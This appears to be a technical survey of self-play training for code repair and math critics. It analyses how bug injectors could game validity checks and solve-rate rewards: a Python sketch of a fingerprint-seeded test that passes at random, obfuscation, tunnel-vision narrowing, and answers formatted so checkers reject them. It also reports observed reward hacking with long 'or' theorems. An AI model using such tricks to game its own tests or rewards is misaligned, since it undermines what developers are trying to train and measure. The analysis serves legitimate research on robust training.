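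The same weakness produces false rejects in the injector game. If an injector planted one of those 14 incorrect repairs as a bug, no test would fail, so the check would reject a real bug. A solver could also earn a reward for a repair that did not work.

Rajan then had a model write extra tests to catch the incorrect repairs, but most of the new tests were wrong. Of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct solution. One checked that a Django function decoded special characters, though the function is meant to encode them. Another supplied the same argument twice and crashed. A model judge that read the tests without running them missed such mistakes. It rated 10 of 11 weak test suites as repaired, but when Rajan ran a sample of eight tests it had approved, six failed on the correct solution and only one worked as intended.

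Running a new test on the original code exposes this kind of defect immediately, because the test fails both before and after the edit. Rajan added that step and let the model try again after each rejection, and 9 of the 11 suites then passed the whole procedure. Wei and colleagues achieve the same effect by requiring tests to pass on the original code. This check doesn't catch a test like the one that demands "0-0-0", which passes on the original code and fails on a reasonable alternative.

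## Bugs that pass the check but cannot be learned from

A check can correctly accept a bug that teaches the solver nothing. GRPO and similar algorithms learn from differences between several attempts at the same task, so they get no signal when every attempt repairs the bug or none does. Liang and colleagues gave their model four attempts at each of 63 injected bugs that had passed their checks. All four attempts failed on 47 of the bugs, and all four succeeded on three. Only 13 bugs (21%) had a mixture of successes and failures.

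A stronger model repaired 17 of the 47 bugs at least once in four attempts. After brief training on the stronger model's repairs, the weaker model began to succeed on three of the five such bugs that the researchers retested. Neither model repaired the other 30, which may be impossible to trace or only harder than the 17.

To avoid useless bugs, many systems base the injector's reward on the solve rate, with the highest reward for bugs that are difficult but possible to repair. Wei and colleagues argue in an appendix to their Self-play SWE-RL paper that a capable injector could get this reward without teaching the solver anything.

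### The solve rate that pays best

Under the reward formula from the previous section, a valid bug earns 1 − 1.8*s*, or −0.8 if the solve rate *s* is 0 or 1. The lowest *s* above zero therefore earns the most, but the system estimates *s* from only eight attempts. If the solver can rarely repair a bug, all eight attempts will often fail, and the injector will earn −0.8. The analysis therefore uses the true solve rate *p*, the chance that any one attempt succeeds, to find which value of *p* earns the injector the most on average.

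Suppose first that a valid bug always earned 1 − 1.8*s*. The average of *s* is *p*, so the average reward would be 1 − 1.8*p*. This formula is already correct when all eight attempts succeed, because it gives −0.8. When all eight fail, it gives 1 instead of −0.8, which is 1.8 too much. Eight failures occur with probability (1 − *p*)⁸, so the expected reward is

*R*(*p*) = 1 − 1.8*p* − 1.8(1 − *p*)⁸

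The slope is zero at the peak, so 8(1 − *p*)⁷ = 1. This gives *p* ≈ 0.26 and an expected reward of about 0.37. Wei and colleagues, reading from a graph, put the peak at around 0.2.

| True solve rate | Chance that all eight attempts fail | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66% | −0.28 |
| 0.125 | 34% | 0.16 |
| 0.26 | 9% | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | under 0.01% | −0.35 |

A bug with a true solve rate of one in eight earns only 0.16 on average, because about a third of the time no attempt repairs it. Any true solve rate between 0.2 and 0.33 earns within 0.04 of the maximum, which may help explain why including the solve rate in the reward made so little difference in the experiments.

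The peak's position depends only on the number of attempts. Changing the 0.8 penalty raises or lowers the curve without moving the peak sideways. The best solve rate would be 0.37 with four attempts per bug and about 0.06 with 64, because more attempts make a rare success easier to detect.

The solver receives +1 for a repair and −1 for a failure, so it does best by repairing every bug. It is meant to improve until it repairs a given kind of bug more than about a quarter of the time, at which point the injector has to find harder bugs. This fails if the injector can hold the solve rate at 0.26 whatever the solver does.

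### How an injector could fix the solve rate

The injector's most direct method is to write a test that ignores the code and passes at random 26% of the time. The solver then succeeds 26% of the time whether it repairs the program, damages it further or leaves it alone. The training algorithm therefore reinforces attempts at random, so its updates to the solver average out to zero.

One defense is to require that a test always give the same result on the same code. Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Socratic-SWE*, for example, accept a generated repair task only if its tests are stable across repeated runs. But Wei and colleagues point out that an injector could meet this requirement by deriving the random number from the text of the code. In simplified form, the test would be:

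```python
def test(code):
    if fingerprint(code) == ORIGINAL:
        return "pass"
    random.seed(fingerprint(code))
    return "pass" if random.random() < 0.26 else "fail"
```

The fingerprint works as in the rigged script from the previous section. The first two lines of the function ensure that the original program always passes. For any other text, the fingerprint determines the random number, so rerunning the test gives the same result. But changing even a single space produces a new fingerprint and a new random number, so eight different repairs each have an independent 26% chance of passing.

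The trick has limits. A solver that restores the original text exactly will pass. If all eight attempts produce the same text, they all pass or all fail, and the injector receives −0.8.

If the tests come from the project and the injector can't change them, it could instead make the program itself randomly return a wrong answer or stop with an error. A solver could normally find the responsible line and delete it, so the injector would also have to obfuscate the whole codebase until the solver could no longer understand it. The solver could then make the program worse but not better, so its best response would be to do nothing.

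A rigged test makes a fake flaw look real, but when an injector obfuscates a program and makes it fail at random, the flaw is real and cannot be traced. Even a perfect validity check would be right to accept it. Wei and colleagues' checks set a minimum number of changed files but no maximum, so they would not block such a rewrite for its size alone.

A critic game that ignores difficulty would be even easier to exploit. Under the rewards used by Juneja et al. and Chen et al., an injector would earn the full reward every time it planted a flaw that the critic could never find, with no need for random failures.

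*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes a more general form of the problem. An adversary chooses mazes for an agent and receives a reward equal to the agent's *regret*, the difference between the best possible score on a maze and the agent's score. Two of the mazes look identical to the agent but have the goal in opposite arms of a T. The agent gets 1 for guessing the right arm and −1 for the wrong one, so it averages zero and its regret stays at 1. The ordinary mazes, which it could learn to solve, have a regret of at most 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing the T-shaped mazes, and the agent gets no practice on the others.

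In experiments, learning stalled early against such an adversary. It continued when the researchers preserved the agent's behavior on those mazes and made the adversary choose from the rest. This remedy would be harder to apply to planted bugs, because someone would first have to identify the bugs the solver could never learn to repair.

### The tunnel-vision injector

An injector with much less freedom could still stop the solver's progress by increasing difficulty in only one way. Wei and colleagues call this the "tunnel-vision" strategy and illustrate it with long multiplication. Whenever the solver improves, the injector adds digits until the solve rate falls back to the injector's target. The solver gets somewhat better at multiplying, but it can't learn to multiply numbers of unlimited length, and it never practices anything else. In software, the injector could keep planting one type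 of bug and hide it a little better each time.

The injector could also chain several problems together and require the solver to solve them all. If the solver has an independent 50% chance on each problem, it solves a chain of two 25% of the time. If its chance on each problem rises to 80%, it solves a chain of six 26% of the time, and at 90% it solves a chain of 13 25% of the time. By lengthening the chain as the solver improves, the injector can stay close to its best reward without ever introducing a new kind of problem.

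This strategy lets the solver learn something at first, unlike random failure. Each bug also looks sound on its own, so someone would have to compare many of them to notice that they are all alike.

### Why these strategies may not appear in practice

These are arguments about what an injector could do. Wei and colleagues do not report seeing any of these strategies during training. They add that even an extremely capable injector might fail to devise them if it isn't aware of the game it is playing.

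However, training could favor unstable tests even if the injector doesn't plan to write them or work out why they score higher. Suppose it accidentally writes a test that passes one time in eight on unrepaired code. That test would earn 0.16 on average, whereas a stable test for a bug the solver cannot fix would earn −0.8.

Wei and colleagues suggest several precautions:

- Base the injector's work on a large and varied collection of real code or documents.
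- Keep the injector close to the behavior that its original instructions produced, while still letting it learn to pass the checks and to judge difficulty.
- Stop self-play before it reaches the tunnel-vision strategy.
- Do not expect self-play to improve a model's use of natural language without continued exposure to human language, because models that communicate only with each other may drift away from it.

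Their own system follows some of this advice. It works in real repositories and turns some of the solver's failed repairs into new bugs. These "higher-order" bugs resemble the mistakes a programmer makes while trying to fix something else. The main training runs were also fairly short, at 150 steps.

With longer training, the same method has so far plateaued rather than collapsed. Xiao and colleagues ran Self-play SWE-RL for five rounds on a model with 9 billion parameters. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 42.6% to 47.0% in the first three rounds, but only to 48.0% in the next two. A tunnel-vision injector could cause this plateau, but so could a shortage of new material. Xiao and colleagues favor the second explanation because all the tasks came from a fixed set of repositories. Their own method also leveled off, at 52.0%.

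That method makes it harder for the injector to earn reward from tasks the solver passes or fails by luck. It compares the direction in which each generated task would change the solver with the direction given by a set of trusted tasks, and gives a higher reward for a closer match. A task decided by luck would push the solver in random directions, so its reward should average about zero. However, somebody has to supply trusted tasks that represent the work the solver will eventually do.

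### Narrowing in other self-play systems

The closest observed case of tunnel vision comes from mathematics. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one model, the writer, to write practice theorems and another, the solver, to prove them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They wanted to solve as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems. For each unsolved target, the writer produced a simpler, related theorem, and the solver made eight attempts to prove it. In one version, the writer's reward depended only on the solve rate. The reward was zero if every attempt failed or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% in the batch, and otherwise it was higher for harder theorems.

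After about four million attempts at proofs and theorems, the writer settled on long statements made of many alternatives joined by "or". Proving any one alternative proves the whole statement, so such a theorem can be complicated but still provable. More than 80% of the writer's theorems eventually took this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver received many more theorems it could prove, but it did not progress faster on the targets. The researchers describe this as reward hacking.

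They prevented the collapse by having a guide, a frozen copy of the original model, score each theorem for clarity and relevance to its target. They estimated that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with the guide and 65.5% without it. The difference is small, since their estimates varied by about 1.1 points when they dropped half the data at random. A third version, which had no guide and did not show the writer the targets, gave stronger evidence that suitable difficulty is not enough. The writer still produced many theorems of suitable difficulty, but the solver did no better on the targets than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

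Bailey and colleagues also took the advice to keep the problem-writer near its starting behavior to the extreme, and didn't train it at all. The solver did better than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but worse than when the writer was trained with the targets in view, even without the guide. The solver soon mastered the untrained writer's fixed range of theorems and ran out of useful practice. Restraining an injector too much can therefore lose some of the benefit of self-play.

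Problems can also become less varied in ways that are hard to see from their wording. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied R-Zero, a self-play system for reasoning questions that penalizes the question-writer for repeating similar wording within a batch. During training, the questions increasingly required the same solution methods, even though the penalties fell, which would normally suggest more variety. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits, for instance, may need the same calculation as one about cars and wheels. R-Zero's gains typically stalled or reversed after three rounds. When the researchers penalized repeated methods, including those from earlier rounds, and mixed some old questions into training, the gains continued for five rounds.

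### Drift away from human mistakes

*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* tested whether an injector that has to produce genuine bugs of suitable difficulty will also produce realistic ones. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter model, 900 training tasks and 127 held-out tasks. Each task asked for a short Python function and came with fixed tests and a correct solution. The model both created bugs by editing the solution and repaired them.

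For each task, the injector proposed four bugs, and the solver made four attempts to repair each valid one. The injector received −1 for an invalid bug, −0.2 if all four repairs succeeded or all four failed, and +1 if some succeeded and some failed. The injector was prompted to write one or a few "subtle bugs" that would make a test fail, but not to make them realistic.

To measure the effect, the researchers built BugSourceBench, a benchmark that keeps the tasks and tests the same and varies only the source of the bug. It has four versions:

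- People made between one and four small edits to a correct solution.
- People edited an incorrect solution written by a model.
- A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, made mistakes while trying to solve the task.
- A stronger model, gpt-oss-20b, made mistakes while trying to solve the task.

The bugs in the first version are therefore planted too, though the annotators aimed for mistakes that programmers really make, such as wrong constants, missing edge cases and counting errors.

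The late decline in repair rates under ordinary self-play was steepest on the two kinds of bug that people had helped create. Using separate models for the two roles did not prevent the drift, so having one model do both jobs does not fully explain it.

To counter the drift, the researchers collected 900 reference bugs from the same four sources, using only training tasks. They compared each new bug with these using an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pieces of code. The injector received a small bonus if its edit was closer to the reference bugs than its recent edits had been. The solver also practiced on the reference bugs. The researchers call the combination *anchoring*.

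| Repair rate by source of bug | Before training | Plain self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58.3% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| People editing a model's code | 30.8% | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.1% | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.0% | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| Average | 25.8% | 29.1% | 36.1% |

The gain over plain self-play averaged 7.0 points, but it was about 11 points on bugs written by models and 3.4 points on the two kinds that involved people. On bugs that came entirely from people, the gain was only 1.3 points, which is fewer than two of the 127 tasks and could easily be chance.

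The table also shows that plain self-play left the model no worse than before training, even on human bugs. The decline was from an earlier peak, and the researchers used separate validation tasks to choose which version of each model to report. The size of the decline is uncertain. In the comparison of shared and separate models, plain self-play repaired only 31.7% of the human bugs, about half the rate in the main results and far below the untrained model. With a different starting model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, plain self-play lowered the repair rate on human bugs by less than one percentage point.

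Most of anchoring's 7-point gain came from combining solver practice on the reference bugs with a change to the injector's reward. Adding only the practice to plain self-play raised the average by 0.4 points, while changing only the reward raised it by 1.8. Practice alone therefore explains little of the gain, even though the reference bugs came from the same sources as the test bugs. These results suggest that the solver benefits most from realistic examples when the injector is also producing bugs like them.

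Anchoring also helped on DebugBench, an outside collection of buggy programs, though by less. The untrained model repaired 55.0% of the programs, the model trained with plain self-play 58.7%, and the anchored model 60.3%. Plain self-play therefore taught some skills that carried over to unfamiliar bugs, despite the drift.

Restricting the injector to a fixed set of small edits was less successful. The average repair rate with this restriction was about 23%, below the untrained model's 25.8%. An injector may need some freedom to produce useful bugs, though that freedom also lets it drift.

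### Whether an unrealistic bug counts as gaming

An unrealistic bug can still be a genuine flaw, in which case the validity check is right to accept it. The injector in the anchoring experiments also did what its prompt asked. The designers wanted a solver that was good at repairing the bugs people encounter, but they had not included that aim in the reward.

But one could say that the injector's real task is to provide useful practice. An injector that earns full reward for useless bugs would then be gaming its reward, even if every bug is genuine. Bailey and colleagues take this position about their long "or" statements. Their case is clearer because they had asked the writer for theorems that would help with particular targets.

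Unrealistic bugs can still be useful. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that deleting large pieces of code produces less natural bugs than real development does, yet their solver learned more from these bugs than from trivial one-line changes. *SWE-Hub* (2026) likewise warns that trivial edits, such as reversing a comparison, pass the usual checks but offer little to learn from. Such edits can look realistic, since programmers do reverse comparisons by mistake.

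In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had an agent plant bugs in machine-learning repositories, with up to 60 per repository in their benchmark. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on planted bugs from 200 other repositories, and its score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, rose from 24% to 33%. Planted bugs can therefore teach skills that apply to bugs nobody planted, although this result does not show whether more natural planted bugs would have taught more.

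There is some evidence that accidental bugs make better training data than planted ones. *BugPilot* (2025) asked coding agents to add features to existing software and collected the bugs the agents introduced by accident. Models trained on these bugs did 2% better than models trained on deliberately planted ones, with half as many training examples.

These cases differ in what happens to the injector's reward when the solver improves. With random failure, the reward stays the same because the solver's ability has no effect on the result. This is gaming by any reasonable definition. With bugs that are merely unrealistic, a better solver repairs more of them and the injector has to find new ones, so the solver still learns, though perhaps the wrong things. The tunnel-vision strategy falls between the two, because the solver's progress reduces the injector's reward, but only until the injector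 makes the same kind of problem a little harder.

How much realism matters also depends on what the critic will be used for. A critic that reviews everyday code needs practice on the mistakes programmers and models commonly make. One that has to catch deliberate sabotage may need practice on bugs nobody would write by accident, so an injector modeled on ordinary mistakes could leave it unprepared.

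## Comparing an edited solution with a reference solution

A failing test can show that an edit changed what a program does, but most steps of a mathematical solution cannot be run. Some critic games therefore compare the injector's work with a reference solution. Zou and colleagues compare only the final answer, while Juneja and colleagues compare a single step. Either comparison can show that the work differs from the reference, but a difference doesn't make the work wrong, because a correct answer can be written in several forms and a problem can be solved correctly in several ways.

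### Rewarding a wrong final answer

In Zou and colleagues' Hide and Seek Game, the injector reads a math problem and writes a whole solution meant to contain a subtle error, rather than editing an existing solution. The critic compares this solution with the reference answer and reports any errors, and a fixed solver uses the report to correct the solution.

All the rewards come from one formula, which combines a main reward *m* and a secondary reward *s*, both between 0 and 1:

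*R*(*m*, *s*) = max(*m*, 0.05) × (0.6 + 0.4*s*)

The injector's main reward is 1 if its final answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. A secondary reward depends on format and length. Together, they give a right answer between 0.03 and 0.05 and a wrong one between 0.6 and 1. The floor of 0.05 preserves a small learning signal when the injector produces no wrong answers.

The system then applies the formula again. The result of the first calculation becomes the main reward, and the new secondary reward is higher when the critic and the solver do badly. For a solution with the right format and length, the final rewards are roughly:

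| Outcome | Injector's reward |
|---|---|
| Final answer is right | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Final answer is wrong, critic catches it and solver corrects it | 0.61 |
| Final answer is wrong, critic misses it and solver fails | 0.99 |

The injector gains 0.38 by fooling the critic and loses about 0.58 by writing a correct answer instead of getting caught. These amounts give a penalty *c* of about 1.5 in the formula for when faking is worthwhile. With the earlier values of *f* = 0.9 and *g* = 0.02, faking would be worthwhile only if the check accepted more than about 64% of fakes.

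But if the injector finds a form of the correct answer that the checking program always rejects, *a* is 1 for that form and the penalty has no effect.

### Right answers in an unexpected form

Correct answers are often written differently from the answer key. A typical checker extracts the final answer, standardizes the notation and compares the result with the key, but it can still mark a right answer wrong. *TinyV* (2025) gives examples, including an interval that ends in ∞ where the key has +∞, and a formula written as "2x" where the key has "2 x". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) adds that hand-written rules have trouble with units, as in an answer of "3 hours".

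*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measured the problem by rewriting reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two of the four were the same program with different settings, and they disagreed on about half of the pairs. With the program's default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and adding a period to the end of an answer could get it rejected.

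These rates describe rewrites that Xin constructed, and ordinary models may seldom write answers in those forms. But checkers also reject correct answers from real models. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% were correct. They also report that rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer but reject between 7% and 14% of correct ones on average.

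In ordinary training, rejecting correct answers is the safer kind of mistake for a checker to make. When Egashira and colleagues made a checker reject correct answers that used a common marker for displayed formulas, the model stopped using the marker and ended up nearly as accurate as one trained with a perfect checker. In another experiment, the checker rejected correct answers written in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

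The Hide and Seek Game reverses the incentive by rewarding the injector when the checker marks an answer wrong. A right answer in a form the checker rejects therefore passes as a genuine flaw. An injector could learn to seek out these forms, which an ordinary model learns to avoid. If the critic correctly marks the answer as right and the solver leaves it unchanged, the injector receives a reward of 0.99, the same as for the subtlest genuine error.

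How the game chooses the critic's training examples could make this worse. The injector writes eight solutions to each problem, and the critic trains on the one with the highest reward. If 2% of the injector's solutions were right answers in a rejected form, about 15% of the groups of eight would contain at least one. If the critic caught the errors in all the other solutions in a group, it would train on the right answer and lose reward for judging it correctly. Zou and colleagues do not report how often their checker rejected right answers, so the share of such solutions is unknown.

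A checker can also fail to return a verdict. One of the programs in Xin's audit crashed or ran out of time on 12.7% of the rewritten answers, although it was right about all the others. If a training system treats "no verdict" as "wrong", an injector could earn the reward by writing an answer the checker can't process.

The same program made the opposite mistake with large numbers. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it rejected 1,001 when the key was 1,000 but accepted 10,001 when the key was 10,000. An injector that planted a genuine off-by-one error in a large answer would get almost no credit.

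### A changed last line

Even when the final answer is really wrong, the reasoning may be sound. An injector can solve the problem correctly and then change the number on the last line. The flaw is genuine, so the final-answer check correctly accepts it, but the critic can learn little from it except to check the last line.

Zou and colleagues looked for this shortcut in their own game and in two simpler versions, using 94 test problems. When they trained the injector without a critic, 31.9% of its solutions had sound reasoning but a wrong final answer, and most of these also gave the error away in another obvious way. When they rewarded the injector for fooling a fixed rating model, 94.6% of the solutions contained an obvious mistake or clue. In the full game, 92.6% had neither problem. The full game and the version without a critic used the same check, so the improvement came from the critic,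 which made obvious errors less rewarding.

This does not show that the remaining solutions contained genuine flaws, because a right answer in a rejected form would also have neither problem. Zou and colleagues measured subtlety by how often five models failed to correct the injector's solutions, and the failure rate was 56% for the full game and 27% for training without a critic. But a model that left a right answer in a rejected form unchanged would count as failing to correct it, so more of these fakes would raise the measured subtlety. The researchers also chose the final version of their model by the lowest rate of successful correction, which would favor fakes if there were any.

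The trained critic's reports still helped the five models, which corrected 66% to 70% of the flawed solutions with them, compared with 36% to 53% with their own reports. Some of those solutions must therefore have contained errors that could be found and fixed. However, the critic had the reference answer during training, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how it would perform on new problems without an answer key.

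### Flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer

A final-answer check rejects any flaw that doesn't change the answer. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines a small model's solutions to competition problems to study how flawed solutions can still reach the correct answer. In one example, a solution finds *x* = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of *x*, so the answer is still 5. In another, a solution simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which happens to give the correct result, 1/4.

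The most common of the six kinds of flaw they identified was skipping a necessary condition, such as dividing by *x* without checking that *x* isn't zero. It accounted for 34 of the 131 cases. In other cases, the model tested a few examples and declared a general rule, or wrote down the right answer after a failed derivation.

Solutions to hard problems can often reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), people read a set of solutions to olympiad-style problems. Of the 117 solutions with the right final answer, only 49.6% had sound reasoning.

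If the injector in the Hide and Seek Game changed 5 to −5 in the absolute-value problem, it would earn a reward of at most 0.05. A critic that reported the wrong sign as an error would also lose reward, because it would disagree with the answer key. Training would therefore teach the injector not to plant such flaws and the critic not to report them. That is acceptable if the task requires only a number, but not if the critic will later review proofs, where readers need to trust the reasoning.

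### Checking a single step

Juneja and colleagues avoid this problem by judging the step itself. They train a *process reward model*, a critic that judges each step of a solution. Their injector rewrites one step of a worked solution from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and a program they call an oracle decides whether the new step is wrong. In a plain-language summary, they explain that they use fast automatic checks for this instead of a person or a large AI judge.

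The oracle first applies four filters, all of which the edited step must pass:

- It is between half and twice as long as the reference step.
- Its embedding has a similarity of between 0.5 and 0.9 to that of the reference step.
- It is not identical to the reference step.
- Its edit distance from the reference step is at most 0.35. Edit distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1.

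The filters stop the injector from copying the reference or writing something unrelated. They have no bearing on whether the edited step is right. That depends on seven further tests, which the paper calls validators:

| Validator | When it signals an error |
|---|---|
| Symbolic comparison | The formulas in the two steps do not simplify to the same thing |
| Numeric comparison | The two steps give values that differ by more than 0.000001 |
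| Legality | The step contains a forbidden operation, such as dividing by zero |
| Theorem conditions | The step uses a theorem whose conditions do not hold |
| Units | The units are inconsistent |
| Names and numbers | The share of names, numbers and operators common to both steps is between 0.5 and 0.95 |
| Variables | A symbol has a different role from the one it has in the reference |

Only the validators for legality, theorem conditions and units check whether the step itself is correct. The other four measure differences from the reference. The paper does not explain how a program verifies that a theorem's conditions hold.

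The rule for combining the seven results is also unclear. As printed, it counts a step as wrong only if all seven indicate an error. Very few errors could meet that standard. For example, the paper presents a miscount of the faces of a die as one of the injector's early errors, but that mistake doesn't involve dividing by zero, misusing a theorem or mixing up units. The working program presumably combined the results differently.

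The symbolic and numeric comparisons abstain when a step contains nothing they can calculate, and the paper does not define how an abstention affects the final result. If it counted as a sign of error, harmless rewording could help a fake flaw pass the check. If it counted as a sign of correctness, the printed rule could not mark any step written purely in words as wrong. If the program ignored it, the decision would depend more on the remaining validators, including the one that only measures overlap.

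Nor does the paper specify what happens to an edit that fails the filters, so the oracle might label an absurd rewrite "correct".

### A true statement with a different value

One of the paper's examples shows why comparing values isn't enough. A die's faces are numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability of rolling a 2 on the second roll. The reference step gives a probability of 1/3 that the first roll is odd and 2/3 that it is even.

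Suppose the reference step stated only the first of these facts: "Two of the six faces are odd, so the chance of an odd number is 2/6 = 1/3." The injector could replace it with either of these sentences:

- "Four of the six faces are even, so the chance of an even number is 4/6 = 2/3."
- "Three of the six faces are odd, so the chance of an odd number is 3/6 = 1/2."

The sentence about even numbers is true, and the one about three odd faces contains the miscount from the paper. The oracle's tests would give these results, assuming that the program compares the final value in each sentence:

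| Test | True sentence | False sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance (limit 0.35) | 0.18, passes | 0.08, passes |
| Symbolic and numeric comparison | Signal an error, because 2/3 is not 1/3 | Signal an error, because 1/2 is not 1/3 |
| Legality, theorem conditions, units | No error | No error |
| Overlap of numbers and operators (0.5 to 0.95) | 0.64, signals an error | 0.80, signals an error |

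Neither sentence contains a variable, so the last validator can't distinguish them either. Since every validator gives the same result for both, no rule for combining those results could accept the miscount as a flaw and reject the true statement. The similarity filter might block one of them, but only because of how close its wording is to the reference.

If the oracle accepted the true sentence as a flaw, the injector could use the same trick in many solutions, for example by giving the value of a different variable or swapping the order of two calculations. A check that tests whether a solver can still finish the problem would probably reject such edits, because a true statement seldom stops a solver from reaching the answer.

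Comparing values can also miss a genuine flaw. Suppose the reference step simplifies 16/64 by dividing the top and bottom by 16, and the injector crosses out the sixes instead. Both steps give 1/4, so the symbolic and numeric comparisons find no difference. The oracle would then probably label the invalid step "correct".

The die problem also shows the injector improving during training. At step 500 it miscounted the odd faces, and at step 1,000 it doubled every number after an odd roll instead of only the odd ones. By step 3,000 it had correctly found that the chance of a 2 is 1/3 after an odd first roll and 1/6 after an even one, but it averaged the two equally and got 1/4. An even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the correct answer is the weighted average, 2/9.

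This last error is genuine and subtle, but it is unclear how it passed the filters. The edited step is about 80% longer than the reference step printed with it, and that difference in length alone puts the edit distance at 0.44 or more, above the limit of 0.35. The injector may have been editing a later step that the paper does not show. The example is therefore good evidence of what the injector could write, but not of how the oracle judged it.

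### Results and the oracle's unknown error rate

Juneja and colleagues tested their critic by using it to guide four other models on five mathematics benchmarks. They report that the models' accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher with their critic than with the strongest competing one. However, the 20 pairs of scores in their main table give an average gain of only 2.3 points. Their critic did better in 15 pairs, worse in four and equally well in one, so the advantage seems real but smaller than reported.

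The critic also worked as a source of reward for training. A 12-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 86.8% on a set of 500 MATH problems, compared with 80.0% for a copy rewarded only for correct final answers. On JEEBench, a set of harder problems from an Indian entrance exam, the scores were 58.6% and 48.2%.

These gains suggest that many of the oracle's labels were right, since a critic trained mostly on wrong labels would be unlikely to help. They do not show how many fakes the oracle accepted, because the labels on the clean controls did not depend on the oracle and a critic can improve even when some of its training labels are wrong.

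On the project's website, Juneja and colleagues describe the oracle as a source of objective ground truth, but they do not report its error rate. In their tests on part of PRM800K, a large collection of solution steps that people have marked as right or wrong, the trained critic agreed with the human labels more often than competing critics did. Those tests evaluated the critic on ordinary solutions, so they do not show how often the oracle misjudges the injector's edits, where an error would affect the rewards. Gupta and Joshi also cite an estimate that about 20% of the human labels are wrong.

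The critic's one recurring weakness was missing theorems used where their conditions did not hold. In one case, a solver applied a test for alternating series to a series whose terms did not alternate, and the critic accepted the step. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the injector was too small a model to plant errors of this kind. The oracle could also be responsible. If it could not recognize when a theorem's conditions failed, it would seldom have rewarded the injector for such errors, and the critic would have had little practice in finding them.

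## Checking whether the edit makes a solver fail

Comparing a step with a reference step can flag a true statement as an error because its value differs from the reference. Chen and colleagues avoid this by testing whether a solver can still finish the problem. They accept an edit if at least 75% of the solver's attempts succeed from the original step and none succeed from the edited one.

The solver is the same model that wrote the original solution, either Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-32B. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to convert the binary number 1011001 to base 4. The original step correctly combines the converted digits into 1121, and the injector changes this to 11121. A solver that relies on the edited line will give the wrong answer.

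A solver may be unable to finish some problems from any step. Without the 75% requirement, every edit to such a problem would pass the check, including edits that changed nothing.

### Harm to a solver is not the same as an error

A correct step can make a solver fail. In the base-4 problem, the injector could write that binary 1011001 equals 59 in base 16. This is true, and 59 converts easily to 1121 in base 4, but a weak solver might give 59 as the final answer or make a mistake in the extra conversion. If every attempt failed, the check would accept a true statement as a flaw.

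Chen and colleagues do not report any edits like this, but their instructions to the injector allow them. The injector chooses among logical errors, calculation errors, misunderstood conditions, wrong rules or formulas, and wrong approaches. The examples in the instructions include "introduction of irrelevant inequality" and "incomplete solution", and a step could fit either description without containing a false statement.

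The critic started from a somewhat different standard. It first learned from critiques rewritten by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told not to treat an incomplete partial solution as an error. If an injector left out part of a step and the solver then failed, the check would label the step "flawed", but a critic that followed its early training might reasonably accept it.

The check also rejects genuine flaws when the solver recovers from them. If the solver corrects the extra digit in 11121 in even one attempt, the edit fails the check. An edit also fails if it uses invalid reasoning but doesn't change the answer, such as crossing out the sixes in 16/64. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that recovery is a particular problem with models that review their own reasoning as they go. A stronger solver is less likely to be confused by a correct step, but it also recovers from more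 wrong ones.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) traces both mistakes to the same cause. Whether a step is correct depends only on the step and what came before it, but the chance of reaching the right answer also depends on which model finishes the solution.

### How many attempts the solver needs

The solver's success rate is an estimate from a limited number of attempts. Chen and colleagues give this number only as *N* in their paper and do not specify it in the guide published with their code. They generated four complete solutions to each problem, and 16 for problems of medium difficulty, but used these to select problems and steps. A success rate of exactly 75% requires at least four attempts. Similar studies typically use eight attempts.

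If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *N* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Suppose an edited step is correct but so confusing that the solver succeeds only 30% of the time. Four attempts will all fail 24% of the time, and eight will all fail 6% of the time.

| Chance of success per attempt | All 4 fail | All 8 fail | All 16 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
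| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 30% | 24% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

These figures are the chance that the check falsely accepts a correct edit, provided that the original step meets the 75% requirement. They are also the chance that it rightly accepts a wrong edit, so more attempts reduce false accepts but increase false rejects. If the solver succeeds 10% of the time after either a confusing but correct step or a wrong one, the check can't distinguish the two, however many attempts it uses.

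The check is much better at rejecting edits that don't affect the solver, such as a rewording. These pass only if the solver happens to do well from the original step and then fails every time from the edited one. With four attempts from each step, the chance of this is at most about 2.3%, whatever the solver's true success rate. With eight attempts, it is below 0.1%. To game the check, an injector would need to write steps that are correct but still make the solver fail.

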